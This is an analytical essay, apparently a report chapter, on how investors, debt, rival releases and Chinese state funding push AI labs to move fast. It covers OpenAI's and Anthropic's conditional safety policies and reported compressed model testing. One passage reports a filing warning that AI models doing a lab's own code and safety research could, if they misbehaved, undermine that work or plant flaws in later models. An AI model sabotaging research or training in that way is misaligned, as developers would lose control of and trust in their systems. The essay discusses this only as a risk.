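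A weak model may have made it harder for OpenAI to get a higher valuation from investors. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, relays reports from anonymous sources that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below what the company had hoped for. Insiders largely blamed the disappointing debut of its newest model, GPT-6.2. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, so it can't easily wait for sales to recover. However, technology shares were falling at the time, and investors might have refused the higher valuation even if customers had liked the new model.

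Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026 on revenue of $33.24 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), but most of that loss wasn't money spent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes about $80 billion of it, from the first half of the year, to notes Anthropic had issued that convert into shares. The notes rose in value with the shares, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months, and it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had ever raised.

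Anthropic nevertheless raised another $81.34 billion when it listed on the stock market in November. It needed so much because of its commitments to buy computing power, not because of past losses. Mowshowitz puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) links to a later figure of $900.9 billion for all committed infrastructure spending. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, so even the lower figure equals about 12 years of sales at that rate. The commitments run over several years and Anthropic is growing quickly, but it can only meet them comfortably if that growth continues. A lab can therefore be under financial pressure even when it is profitable and has plenty of cash.

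### What investors reward

The companies that build most of the data centres are spending on a similar scale. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on long-lived assets (capital expenditure), mostly data centres and chips, in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Some of this pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud services.

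Investors do not always welcome the extra spending that moving faster requires. Chittum reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell almost 13% after it disclosed $51.4 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter. It was the worst trading day in Alphabet's history. Its cloud revenue had more than doubled, but total revenue and earnings missed forecasts, and investors worried about slower growth in search. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after weak results. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, had fallen from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% because its cloud business grew by 48%, although it had spent less than analysts predicted.

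These reactions reflect many factors, but they suggest that shareholders in the large companies value revenue more than spending or technical leadership. These shareholders can even slow a company down if the revenue doesn't appear. Investors in the private labs have less revenue to judge by, so a lead in capability probably matters more to them. Both kinds of investor still give labs a reason to turn research into products quickly.

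Debt makes it harder for a company to change its plans. The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) gives a broader figure of slightly more than $4 trillion, which includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt already issued. In the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, its Financial Policy Committee called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one area was increasingly likely to spread to others. Anthropic's funding is partly circular because Google and Amazon own shares in it and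 also sell it computing power, so some of the money they invest returns to them as sales.

The Bank was worried about the financial system, and it didn't claim that borrowing makes labs less careful. But borrowing does give labs a reason to hurry, because interest and lease payments fall due whether or not a model is ready. Each month of delay therefore costs a company with heavy commitments more than it would cost one that had spent only its own savings. A fall in AI investment could slow labs down by leaving less money for large training runs, or it could speed them up, since a lab short of cash might rush out whatever it could sell.

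### What a rival's release changes

Customers can switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing. He attributes this partly to models that users disliked at a time when OpenAI's Astra impressed them. OpenAI grew 50% that quarter, but its sales then stalled after GPT-6.2, so the advantage seems to have shifted within a few months. A lab that grows 45% in a bad quarter can survive a few more weeks of testing. Executives still feel pressure to hurry, partly because they don't know in advance whether they will be behind for a month or permanently.

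Labs can also lose researchers to rivals. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers also want chips for their experiments. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, gives this as one reason Chinese researchers move to American labs. Access to chips probably affects moves between American labs as well, so a lab may need to keep raising money just to keep its staff.

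Labs now release models very frequently. Between 12 November and 11 December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Google released Gemini 3 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI launched new models within minutes of each other. That autumn, Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. This clustering fits the idea that labs respond to each other, but it doesn't show that any of them tested less. Some releases may be different sizes of one model, or small updates that need less testing. One of the four Gemini models, Carbon, was at first open only to selected users, which can be a precaution.

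Internal alarms are more direct evidence that labs react to rivals. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. OpenAI declared its own three years later, soon after Google released Gemini 3. According to press accounts of an internal memo, Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health products. GPT-5.2 came out ten days later. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the extra resources had helped but weren't why the model was released that week. A large model takes much longer than ten days to build, so the code red can't have started the project, though it may have affected the final schedule. The postponed projects were commercial, so the episode shows that a lab hurried because of a domestic rival, but not that safety suffered.

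The best-known case that does involve safety is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to be ahead of Google, and that safety staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the testing into a single week. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams but denied cutting corners. If the newspapers' anonymous sources are right, the date of a competitor's event determined how long the testers had.

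In April 2025 the Financial Times cited sources who said that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups only days to evaluate some models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, so a test lasting a few days could have missed them. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests mostly find the problems that someone thought to test for, so they don't fully replace months of testing by people, who can find problems nobody expected. Still, OpenAI's claim is plausible, and time alone is a poor measure of quality.

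Company documents support part of this account. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks, and said it was building automated evaluations to keep up with more frequent model updates. OpenAI thus acknowledged that the speed of releases had changed how it tested them, though it didn't say that the tests had become worse.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 as saying that the company's core plan is to have its models develop their successors, and that its business will lose to rivals if this fails. Nolan reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026) that the company also warns that its models already write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. If those models misbehaved, they could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training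 of later models. On this reading, Anthropic is telling investors that competition requires a method that could weaken its control over its own systems. Lawyers encourage companies to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so we can't infer from the warning how likely Anthropic thinks this is. But the company had little reason to exaggerate its dependence on a risky method to potential investors.

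### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a conditional safety commitment, which is a promise of caution that a lab may relax if its rivals don't match it. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

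The argument for this clause is that strict safeguards at one lab achieve little if the same dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere. That holds for some misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, because the attacker will use whichever model is easiest. The argument is weaker for an AI that escapes its developer's control, since a second uncontrolled system adds its own danger. The promise to stay safer than the rival also gives little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards, because the lab could keep it by being only slightly safer.

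Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, in version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Since 2023 it had promised to pause training or delay a release if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. An exception added in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. The new policy dropped the general promise to pause even if rivals didn't. TIME reported that Anthropic would delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The policy kept other promises that don't depend on rivals, including one to publish regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

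Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy similarly states that if careful developers stop, the least careful ones set the pace. Kaplan denied that Anthropic was giving in to commercial incentives, and the company also cited the lack of government action and the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a danger threshold. These reasons may be sincere, but they are still reasons for accepting more risk because rivals exist, so the change fits the definition of race pressure.

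OpenAI's policy is to keep its safeguards by default, with an exception if a competitor behaves badly. Under Anthropic's policy, the company continues development by default and makes an exception for pausing if it is far enough ahead to give up some of its lead. It may rarely be that far ahead when several labs are close together. Mowshowitz finds the same attitude in the October filing, where Anthropic supports limits on the pace of development only if the whole industry adopts them.

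### Which rival is closest?

Neither policy distinguishes between American and Chinese rivals, but the competitor in the reported incidents, the GPT-4o launch and both code reds, was American. The Financial Times named Meta, Google and Musk's xAI as the competition behind OpenAI's shorter tests. The main exception to this pattern is the reaction to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Anthropic's public arguments also differ from its dealings with customers. In September 2026, according to EconoTimes, Amodei wrote that not building AI could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", though he added that building it too fast was reckless.

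The gaps between labs may explain why American companies dominate the incidents. Wang estimates that the American frontier labs are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts and have roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Among the American labs, the order changes within weeks. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026. Three weeks later, it ranked models from Anthropic and OpenAI above Google's newest release, Neon. Nobody has a precise figure for the gap between the best two labs, and rankings depend on which tasks the testers choose, but about a month seems reasonable. A gap of more than three months would be hard to reconcile with how often the lead changes.

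The nearest competitor should usually determine how fast the leading lab moves, because a leader that stays ahead of a lab one month behind will also stay ahead of one nine months behind. Customers who leave the leader will also generally choose the next-best product. The leader might now lose first place if it delayed a release by several weeks, but if its American competitors disappeared, it could delay by several months and still be first.

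A more hostile rival can still matter more than a closer one, because in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the rival with the lowest ratio of gap to enmity constrains the leader most. If the American runner-up is one month behind and the Chinese one is six to nine months behind, the Chinese lab is the tighter constraint only if it minds losing six to nine times as much. Enmity can't exceed 1, so the American runner-up's would have to be below about 0.17 if the Chinese gap is six months, or 0.11 if it is nine. The fear of Hassabis in OpenAI's early emails was probably much stronger than that. If the American gap is two months, the threshold rises to between 0.22 and 0.33, which is more plausible.

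Google owns shares in Anthropic, so it gains something if Anthropic wins. In the race model, this reduces Google's enmity, much as a pledge to share profits would. Owning the shares doesn't seem to have slowed Google's releases, so the effect may be small.

A Chinese lab can also be the nearest competitor for customers who want a cheap open model. The rival that matters under OpenAI's clause is the least careful one with a dangerous capability, even if it isn't close to the frontier. A Chinese lab six to nine months behind couldn't trigger the clause when OpenAI first reached a new capability, but it might later that year.

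Today's gaps matter less if the race lasts many years. A lab nine months behind could catch up, particularly if the leader runs short of electricity or money. Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run, but he has become more doubtful as the gap in computing capacity has widened. An American executive who expects the decisive moment in 2035 could reasonably worry about China more than about Google, but that worry is little reason to shorten next month's safety tests.

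### Customers, insurers and owners who might slow a lab down

Customers reward quality and reliability as well as speed. GPT-6.2 seems to have hurt OpenAI's sales growth because it disappointed buyers, and releasing it sooner wouldn't have helped. A business that lets an AI system handle its accounts also wants the system to follow instructions and not delete files. But customers give a lab little reason to look for rare, catastrophic failures.

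Insurers could in principle give labs a reason to be careful, since they can charge careless companies more or refuse to cover them. But Anthropic warns in its filing that the insurance industry may not have enough capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Nolan. An insurer that can't cover the loss has little influence over how a lab behaves, so insurance is likely to encourage care mainly about moderate accidents.

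Labs sometimes accept delays. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic disclosed it had postponed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. If the nearest American rival is about a month behind, that was a substantial sacrifice. But the safeguards also protected Anthropic's most valuable property, and a thief would have handed its work to a competitor. A month's delay to investigate a danger that mainly threatened other people would be better evidence of restraint.

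Anthropic has also tried to protect its leaders from shareholders. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people affected by its conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out how it divides control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. The public can buy only Class A shares, whose holders cannot outvote the co-founders on those matters.

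The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* cites two people who said the extra votes were meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholder pressure. The protection is strong, but the Class F share that provides it disappears if for 90 days fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, as Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share follows the split among the public shareholders. The trust's own share has no end date.

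This structure should make it hard for a fund manager to remove Amodei for delaying a release. Anthropic still faces other commercial pressures, since customers can leave, lenders can refuse to lend and it has to pay for its computing power. The founders also have a stake in the share price. Lichtenberg reports that each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $23 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with more than $4 billion.

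Founder control can speed a company up as well as slow it down. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes, and Meta still plans to spend at least $135 billion this year. Alphabet's shareholders, who were alarmed in October, might usefully slow the company if they had more power. Insulating a lab from shareholders therefore helps only if the people in control are more cautious than the shareholders. Anthropic's founders may be more cautious, but the trust doesn't guarantee it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than one focused on AI safety, and he reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

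Formal control of a lab can fail, as it did at OpenAI. In November 2023 its nonprofit board, which had no duty to investors, removed Altman as chief executive, partly over concerns about his honesty. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it couldn't run a lab without researchers, and a rival company was ready to hire them.

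## How does China steer AI, and how much of its race is commercial?

The Chinese government publishes plans for AI, invests in AI companies, subsidises their computing and buys their products. But private companies build most of the country's leading models, and they compete with each other at least as fiercely as the American labs do. The government seems to have more influence over what Chinese companies use AI for than over how quickly the best labs improve it.

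### The plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan, the plan to lead the world by 2030 that Musk and Brockman discussed by email. Two years earlier, AI had been only the 11th item in a national policy on the internet, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that since 2017 the leadership has shifted its emphasis back and forth between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how advanced it thinks China's technology is and how the economy is doing.

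In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, a policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It sets targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Geopolitechs interprets them as shares of the population, and American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* as measures of how far AI has spread within the six fields. Officials reporting progress could probably choose the interpretation that makes their results look better.

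In March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities until 2030. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026) counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous plan and four in the one before. Some increase was inevitable because, as DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) points out, this is the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a RAND study by DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026), reports that the government also promises "extraordinary measures" to develop key technologies such as chips.

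These documents set priorities and leave most of the details to local officials, whose promotion depends largely on visible economic results. City and provincial governments therefore write their own plans. Boullenois and colleagues found two local policies with AI in the title in 2016 and 584 in 2025. DiPippo and colleagues find that coordination is strongest when Beijing is setting the agenda and weaker when plans are carried out, partly because local economic agencies still answer mainly to local governments.

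### From a national fund to a start-up

Much of the state's money reaches start-ups through guidance funds, which invest government money in priority industries and try to attract private money alongside it. China had fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 ten years later. The Ministry of Finance contributes to the national venture capital guidance fund, which dates from 2025 and has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion). Leia Wang's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* draws on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees to explain how the money moves.

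1. The national fund passes the yuan to a regional fund, such as the one for the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai. National money of this kind is supposed to stay invested for 15 to 20 years.
2. The regional fund passes it to a smaller fund, which a private venture capital firm typically runs. Local officials attach conditions along the way. They change posts every three to five years, so they want results before their next review. They often require the start-up to bring some of the money back into the local economy too.
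3. The venture capital firm buys shares in the start-up. Chinese venture funds have shorter lives than Western ones, so the firm usually insists on a redemption clause. If the start-up misses a revenue target or a deadline for going public, it must buy the shares back with interest.

More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals contain a redemption clause, and about two-thirds of the time the founder is personally liable. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court gives investors six months to demand redemption once a start-up misses its target, so even patient investors have a reason not to wait. Investors also want to collect before other investors take the company's remaining cash. Money originally invested for 20 years therefore reaches the start-up with a demand for returns within three to five years.

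DiPippo and colleagues report a milder version of the same problem. They put the typical life of a guidance fund at six or seven years, whereas companies developing difficult technologies often need 12 to 15. To fix this, the government issued guidelines in January 2025 against judging a fund on the profit or loss of a single project or year, and Shanghai has created a 10 billion yuan fund with a 15-year horizon. It is too early to know whether these changes will work.

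This pressure is both state-directed and commercial. The money is public, but the deadline comes partly from officials' careers and partly from private contracts. A founder who could lose personal savings has a strong reason to hurry, even if nobody in Beijing wants the company to go faster. But the contracts reward quick sales or a stock-market listing, so they may push a start-up away from AGI research that would take ten years to pay off.

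### What the headline figures measure

Wang puts the registered capital of guidance funds at 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) at the end of 2024, which is more than investors had paid in. Excluding funds for public infrastructure, the total is 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion. DiPippo and colleagues give a figure of more than 13 trillion yuan by 2025, but only about half of that had been invested. Nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023, and the rest went to other industries.

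The national fund specifically for AI is much smaller. Two ministries set it up in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), some of it from an existing fund for the chip industry. It has to cover chips, data, robots and self-driving cars as well as AI models. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan in its second round, and Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about 90 times the whole fund on long-lived assets in 2026. Provinces usually have to add their own money to get a share of national funding, which raises the total, but probably not by enough to change the comparison.

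In 2024, state capital supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds, partly because private investors had left. Venture fundraising was at its lowest level in almost a decade. Foreign investors had taken part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018, but in only about 20% by 2023. New financial rules and the crackdown on internet companies had discouraged domestic investors. The 82% covers every industry and excludes what companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits. It is therefore good evidence that a new Chinese start-up will probably depend on state money, but weak evidence about who pays for the country's most advanced models.

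### Vouchers, public purchasing and party committees

Local governments also help companies pay for computing power. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) describes how cities including Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen issue computing vouchers as part of their own efforts to attract AI companies. A voucher typically covers 30–60% of the cost of renting a data centre to train a model, according to American Affairs. Most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million because cities bid against each other for companies. The city of Beijing pays 40% of the bill if the chips are Chinese and 30% if they are foreign, so its vouchers support Chinese chipmakers too. These sums matter much more to a small start-up than to a frontier lab that raises billions of dollars at a time.

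The government is also a customer. In the first half of 2024, government bodies and state-owned companies invited bids for hundreds of projects that used large AI models. Boullenois and colleagues report that the contracts were worth more than 1.3 billion yuan (about $180 million), over twice the total for all of 2023. Since January 2026, officials comparing bids have also had to treat the price of Chinese products as 20% lower than it is, so a bid of 100 yuan counts as 80. This protects Chinese developers from foreign competitors, but they still have to compete with each other.

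The state can influence companies without paying them much. DiPippo and colleagues describe "golden shares", stakes of 1–2% that state bodies have taken in ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other large internet companies. Even such small stakes can come with a board seat and the power to veto decisions. Chinese law also requires companies to accommodate Communist Party organisations, and by 2018 about half of private firms in a national survey had one. Golden shares and party organisations are mainly tools of oversight. Officials could use them to stop a product they dislike, but there is little sign that they use them to make labs release models sooner.

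### Less money and more mandates

Several kinds of state support have shrunk since the early 2020s. DiPippo and colleagues measured subsidies and tax breaks from the accounts of 5,377 companies listed on China's mainland stock exchanges, and took government purchasing figures from official statistics.

| Type of support | Peak | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Direct subsidies to listed companies | ¥240 billion (2022) | ¥182 billion (2025) |
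| Subsidies as a share of those companies' revenue | 0.46% (2020) | 0.29% (2025) |
| Tax breaks for listed companies | ¥367 billion (2022) | ¥308 billion (2025) |
| Government purchasing as a share of GDP | 4.1% (2016) | 2.5% (2024) |

The main reason is that local governments are short of money. They used to earn a lot by selling land to property developers, but that income collapsed after 2020. Tax breaks also fell because companies made less profit to tax.

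These figures describe Chinese industry in general much better than AI labs. Mainland-listed companies produce only about 9% of the value added in China's economy. The sample leaves out DeepSeek and ByteDance, which aren't listed, and Alibaba and Tencent, whose shares trade elsewhere. DiPippo and colleagues also think total state support has grown in absolute terms along with the economy, so the main change has been in its form.

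China has made its tax deduction for research more generous. Since 2023, any qualifying company that spends 100 yuan on research can subtract 200 yuan from its taxable profit. At the standard 25% tax rate, this saves it 50 yuan, twice as much as an ordinary deduction. A profitable company like Tencent gains a lot, but a start-up with no profits gains nothing at first.

Beijing has also turned to mandates, which make others bear the cost. For example, officials can push a state-owned power company to try a new Chinese machine before anyone knows how well it works. The same approach suits AI, because the government can tell state-owned companies to adopt it at their own expense. These mandates create customers for existing AI, but they do much less to pay for the next frontier model, which may cost billions before it has any customers.

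### Price cuts, poaching and rival provinces

The release of ChatGPT set off what the Chinese call the "hundred model war". About two-fifths of the world's large language models were Chinese by the middle of 2023. There were at least 130 of them, and many were nearly identical. Large companies such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent were competing with start-ups such as Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax. Robin Li, the chief executive of Baidu, called the contest a significant waste of resources, especially computing power.

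The companies then began to compete on price. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days (Lin, 2026, *Forged in a Knife Fight*). Customers responded by using far more AI. Models on China's public clouds processed almost five times as much text in the first half of 2025 as in the whole of 2024. Two years after ByteDance's cut, DeepSeek permanently reduced the price of its V4-Pro model by 75%.

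Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software, including AI. Boullenois and colleagues cite a ranking of the world's 100 biggest AI applications by recurring revenue in which only four Chinese companies appear, with 1.23% of the revenue. Some Chinese developers therefore look abroad for customers. MiniMax earned 19% of its revenue overseas in 2023 and more than 70% by 2025.

Chinese labs poach each other's staff, much as American ones do. Lin reports that ByteDance, Tencent and others have offered millions to researchers at rival companies. China's frontier labs are all within a two-hour flight of one another, which makes it easier for researchers to move.

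Provincial governments add to the competition by supporting rival companies. More than 30 of them have their own money and favoured companies, and some invest in companies from other provinces. In its AI plan, Anhui province justifies its investments by citing competition with other regions, rather than national security or instructions from Beijing. President Xi Jinping complained about this in 2025, saying that people launching projects always mention the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asking, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

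DeepSeek is the clearest example of a leading Chinese lab that started without state money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and it took no outside investment until 2026. It therefore avoided the redemption clauses and local reviews that most start-ups face. State investors arrived after DeepSeek was already famous, so their money can't explain its early success.

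Those investors still own very little of DeepSeek. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the second round valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) and that the round's investors together hold 17.3%. State-owned China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the money, or roughly 8 billion yuan, for a 1.3% stake. As with golden shares, though, a small stake could bring more influence than its size suggests.

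Lin concludes that market forces are driving China's rise in AI as much as the state is. For models, the market may matter more than the state. An American company's product set off the hundred model war, ByteDance started the price war, and a hedge fund manager founded DeepSeek. The state's role looks larger in chips, data centres and robots.

### How state signals feed involution

Chinese commentators call this kind of competition, so intense that it destroys the competitors' returns, *neijuan*, or involution. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz popularised the term "involution" in a 1963 study of farming in Java, where more and more people worked the same land without producing more food per person. In AI, companies spend more each year to offer nearly the same product at a lower price.

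The government encourages involution by announcing which industries it wants. When a phrase such as "strategic emerging industries" appears in a national plan, local governments rewrite the rules of their guidance funds to match. Private investors follow because a company in a favoured industry can more easily raise its next round. Founders then move into the industries that are getting funded. These choices are individually sensible but together produce far too many similar companies.

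Humanoid robots are a good example of how China steers AI. Wang writes that in November 2023 the industry ministry published guidelines describing them as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities soon wrote their own robot plans and set up funds. Within two years China had more than 150 manufacturers of humanoid robots. In the first nine months of 2025, start-ups working on robots and other physical AI raised about 50 billion yuan, nearly as much as the national AI fund holds. Investors in other countries were also excited about robots at the time, so the guidelines probably don't explain the whole boom.

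Data centres had a similar problem. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, including many outside the western provinces where the government wanted them. Many data centres have since stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have cancelled more than 100 projects.

In the hundred model war, however, the companies moved first. ChatGPT had already shown that the market was large, and Chinese companies would have rushed into it without any encouragement. The state probably helped more of them start and survive. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra competitors generally make a race more dangerous. A province that keeps a weak lab in business can therefore add to the race pressure on all the other labs, even if its officials only want jobs and tax revenue.

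Beijing is campaigning against involution, or excessive competition, but it also benefits from that competition. Low prices spread AI through the economy, and the companies that survive are often strong exporters. In electric cars, for example, about 500 Chinese ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, but in 2025 one of the survivors, BYD, overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. Officials who remember this may not want to end a price war in AI, even if they see it as wasteful.

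It is less clear whether involution makes Chinese developers careless. Thin profit margins leave a lab less money for training more powerful models, but also less for safety work. Wang notes that the competition also forces companies to update their products rapidly. There is no well-documented Chinese equivalent of the reports that OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's testing into a week, but this may only be because fewer leaks and court documents emerge from Chinese companies.

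### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

Several analysts think the Chinese government cares more about using AI than about reaching AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a competition over efficiency, adoption and physical products such as cars and robots. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* contrasts America's bet on frontier AI with narrower Chinese investments in manufacturing and consumer products. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks overcapacity is useful to Beijing because it speeds up adoption. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* compares China's approach to AI to its earlier policy on electric cars.

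Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, accepts that Beijing wants AI throughout the economy but argues that it also wants AGI and that the two goals support each other. In Johnson's view, adoption brings in money and political support, while frontier research gives China advanced technology that no other country controls. If this is right, China's adoption targets are not evidence against an interest in AGI.

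The wording of China's plans gives Johnson some support. The State Council's 2017 plan listed research on "general artificial intelligence" among its goals, and in 2018 Xi urged scientists to explore AI's uncharted frontiers. But the Chinese word for "general", *tongyong*, can also mean "general-purpose". In June 2025, for instance, the industry ministry told officials to plan for both "general" and "industry-specific" large models. Johnson treats this as a sign that AGI had entered industrial strategy. A more natural reading is that the ministry was distinguishing models like ChatGPT from those built for a single industry, such as steelmaking.

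AI Plus contains evidence for both sides. The State Council asked for more basic theory, new model designs and very large computing clusters, all of which would help a company build AGI. But the policy's headline numbers are about adoption, and the State Council also asked researchers to explore several technical paths rather than back one. These points are closer to American Affairs' conclusion that Beijing hasn't yet settled on a single approach.

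Local officials and investors act on the published text of a plan, and most of them will pursue adoption if the text rewards it. The possibility that leaders are also using the plan to conceal what they really want therefore matters less than it seems to.

Johnson's best evidence comes from local programmes and research institutes. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city and two national ministries support, has worked since 2020 on machines with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city published measures that included "exploring new paths toward AGI". The institute and the measures show that public money pays for AGI research, but not how much, and many of the measures concern shared computing, data and uses in fields such as medicine and finance.

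China has spread computing vouchers among many companies and let provinces build data centres that stand half empty. A government that wanted AGI as soon as possible would probably give its best chips to one or two labs instead. After the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. This left Chinese labs with less computing power than they could have had.

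This is fairly strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but weaker evidence about the long term. The latest round of the state's chip fund is worth 344 billion yuan, almost six times the AI fund, and a government that expected the race for AGI to last 15 years might well build a chip industry first. The emphasis on efficiency is even weaker evidence, because Chinese labs have too few chips to copy the American approach even if they wanted to. If Beijing began gathering the country's best chips in one or two labs, Johnson's view would become much more convincing.

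AGI is clearly a goal for some Chinese companies. American Affairs reports that the chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu have called it their mission, and Jiang reports that Liang has told DeepSeek's investors the same. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Johnson takes Wu's remark as a sign of how the party-state now thinks, but Alibaba sells computing power and will sell more if customers expect AI to keep improving. American executives say similar things, and few people take them as statements of US government policy.

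Several Chinese companies and some state-funded researchers seem to be seriously aiming for AGI. The central government supports that work, among many other things, but it doesn't appear to be running a crash programme. A Chinese lab hurrying toward AGI therefore probably has much the same reasons as an American one, such as its founder's ambition and the fear that a competitor will get there first.

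The state itself mainly pushes for AI to be put to use quickly, which carries a different risk. A city government that has to show 70% adoption by 2027 has a reason to install AI systems before anyone has tested them properly. The State Council also asked officials to introduce AI into government work safely and steadily, but it set no target for that.

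## What happened when Japan's government led a race for advanced computers?

Japan made leadership in AI a national project before China did. In October 1981, its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers that would understand speech, reason like people and explain their conclusions. Americans and Europeans responded with programmes that together cost far more than Japan's. The Japanese project missed its main goals, and the computer industry had little use for what it produced.

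### One institute and one design

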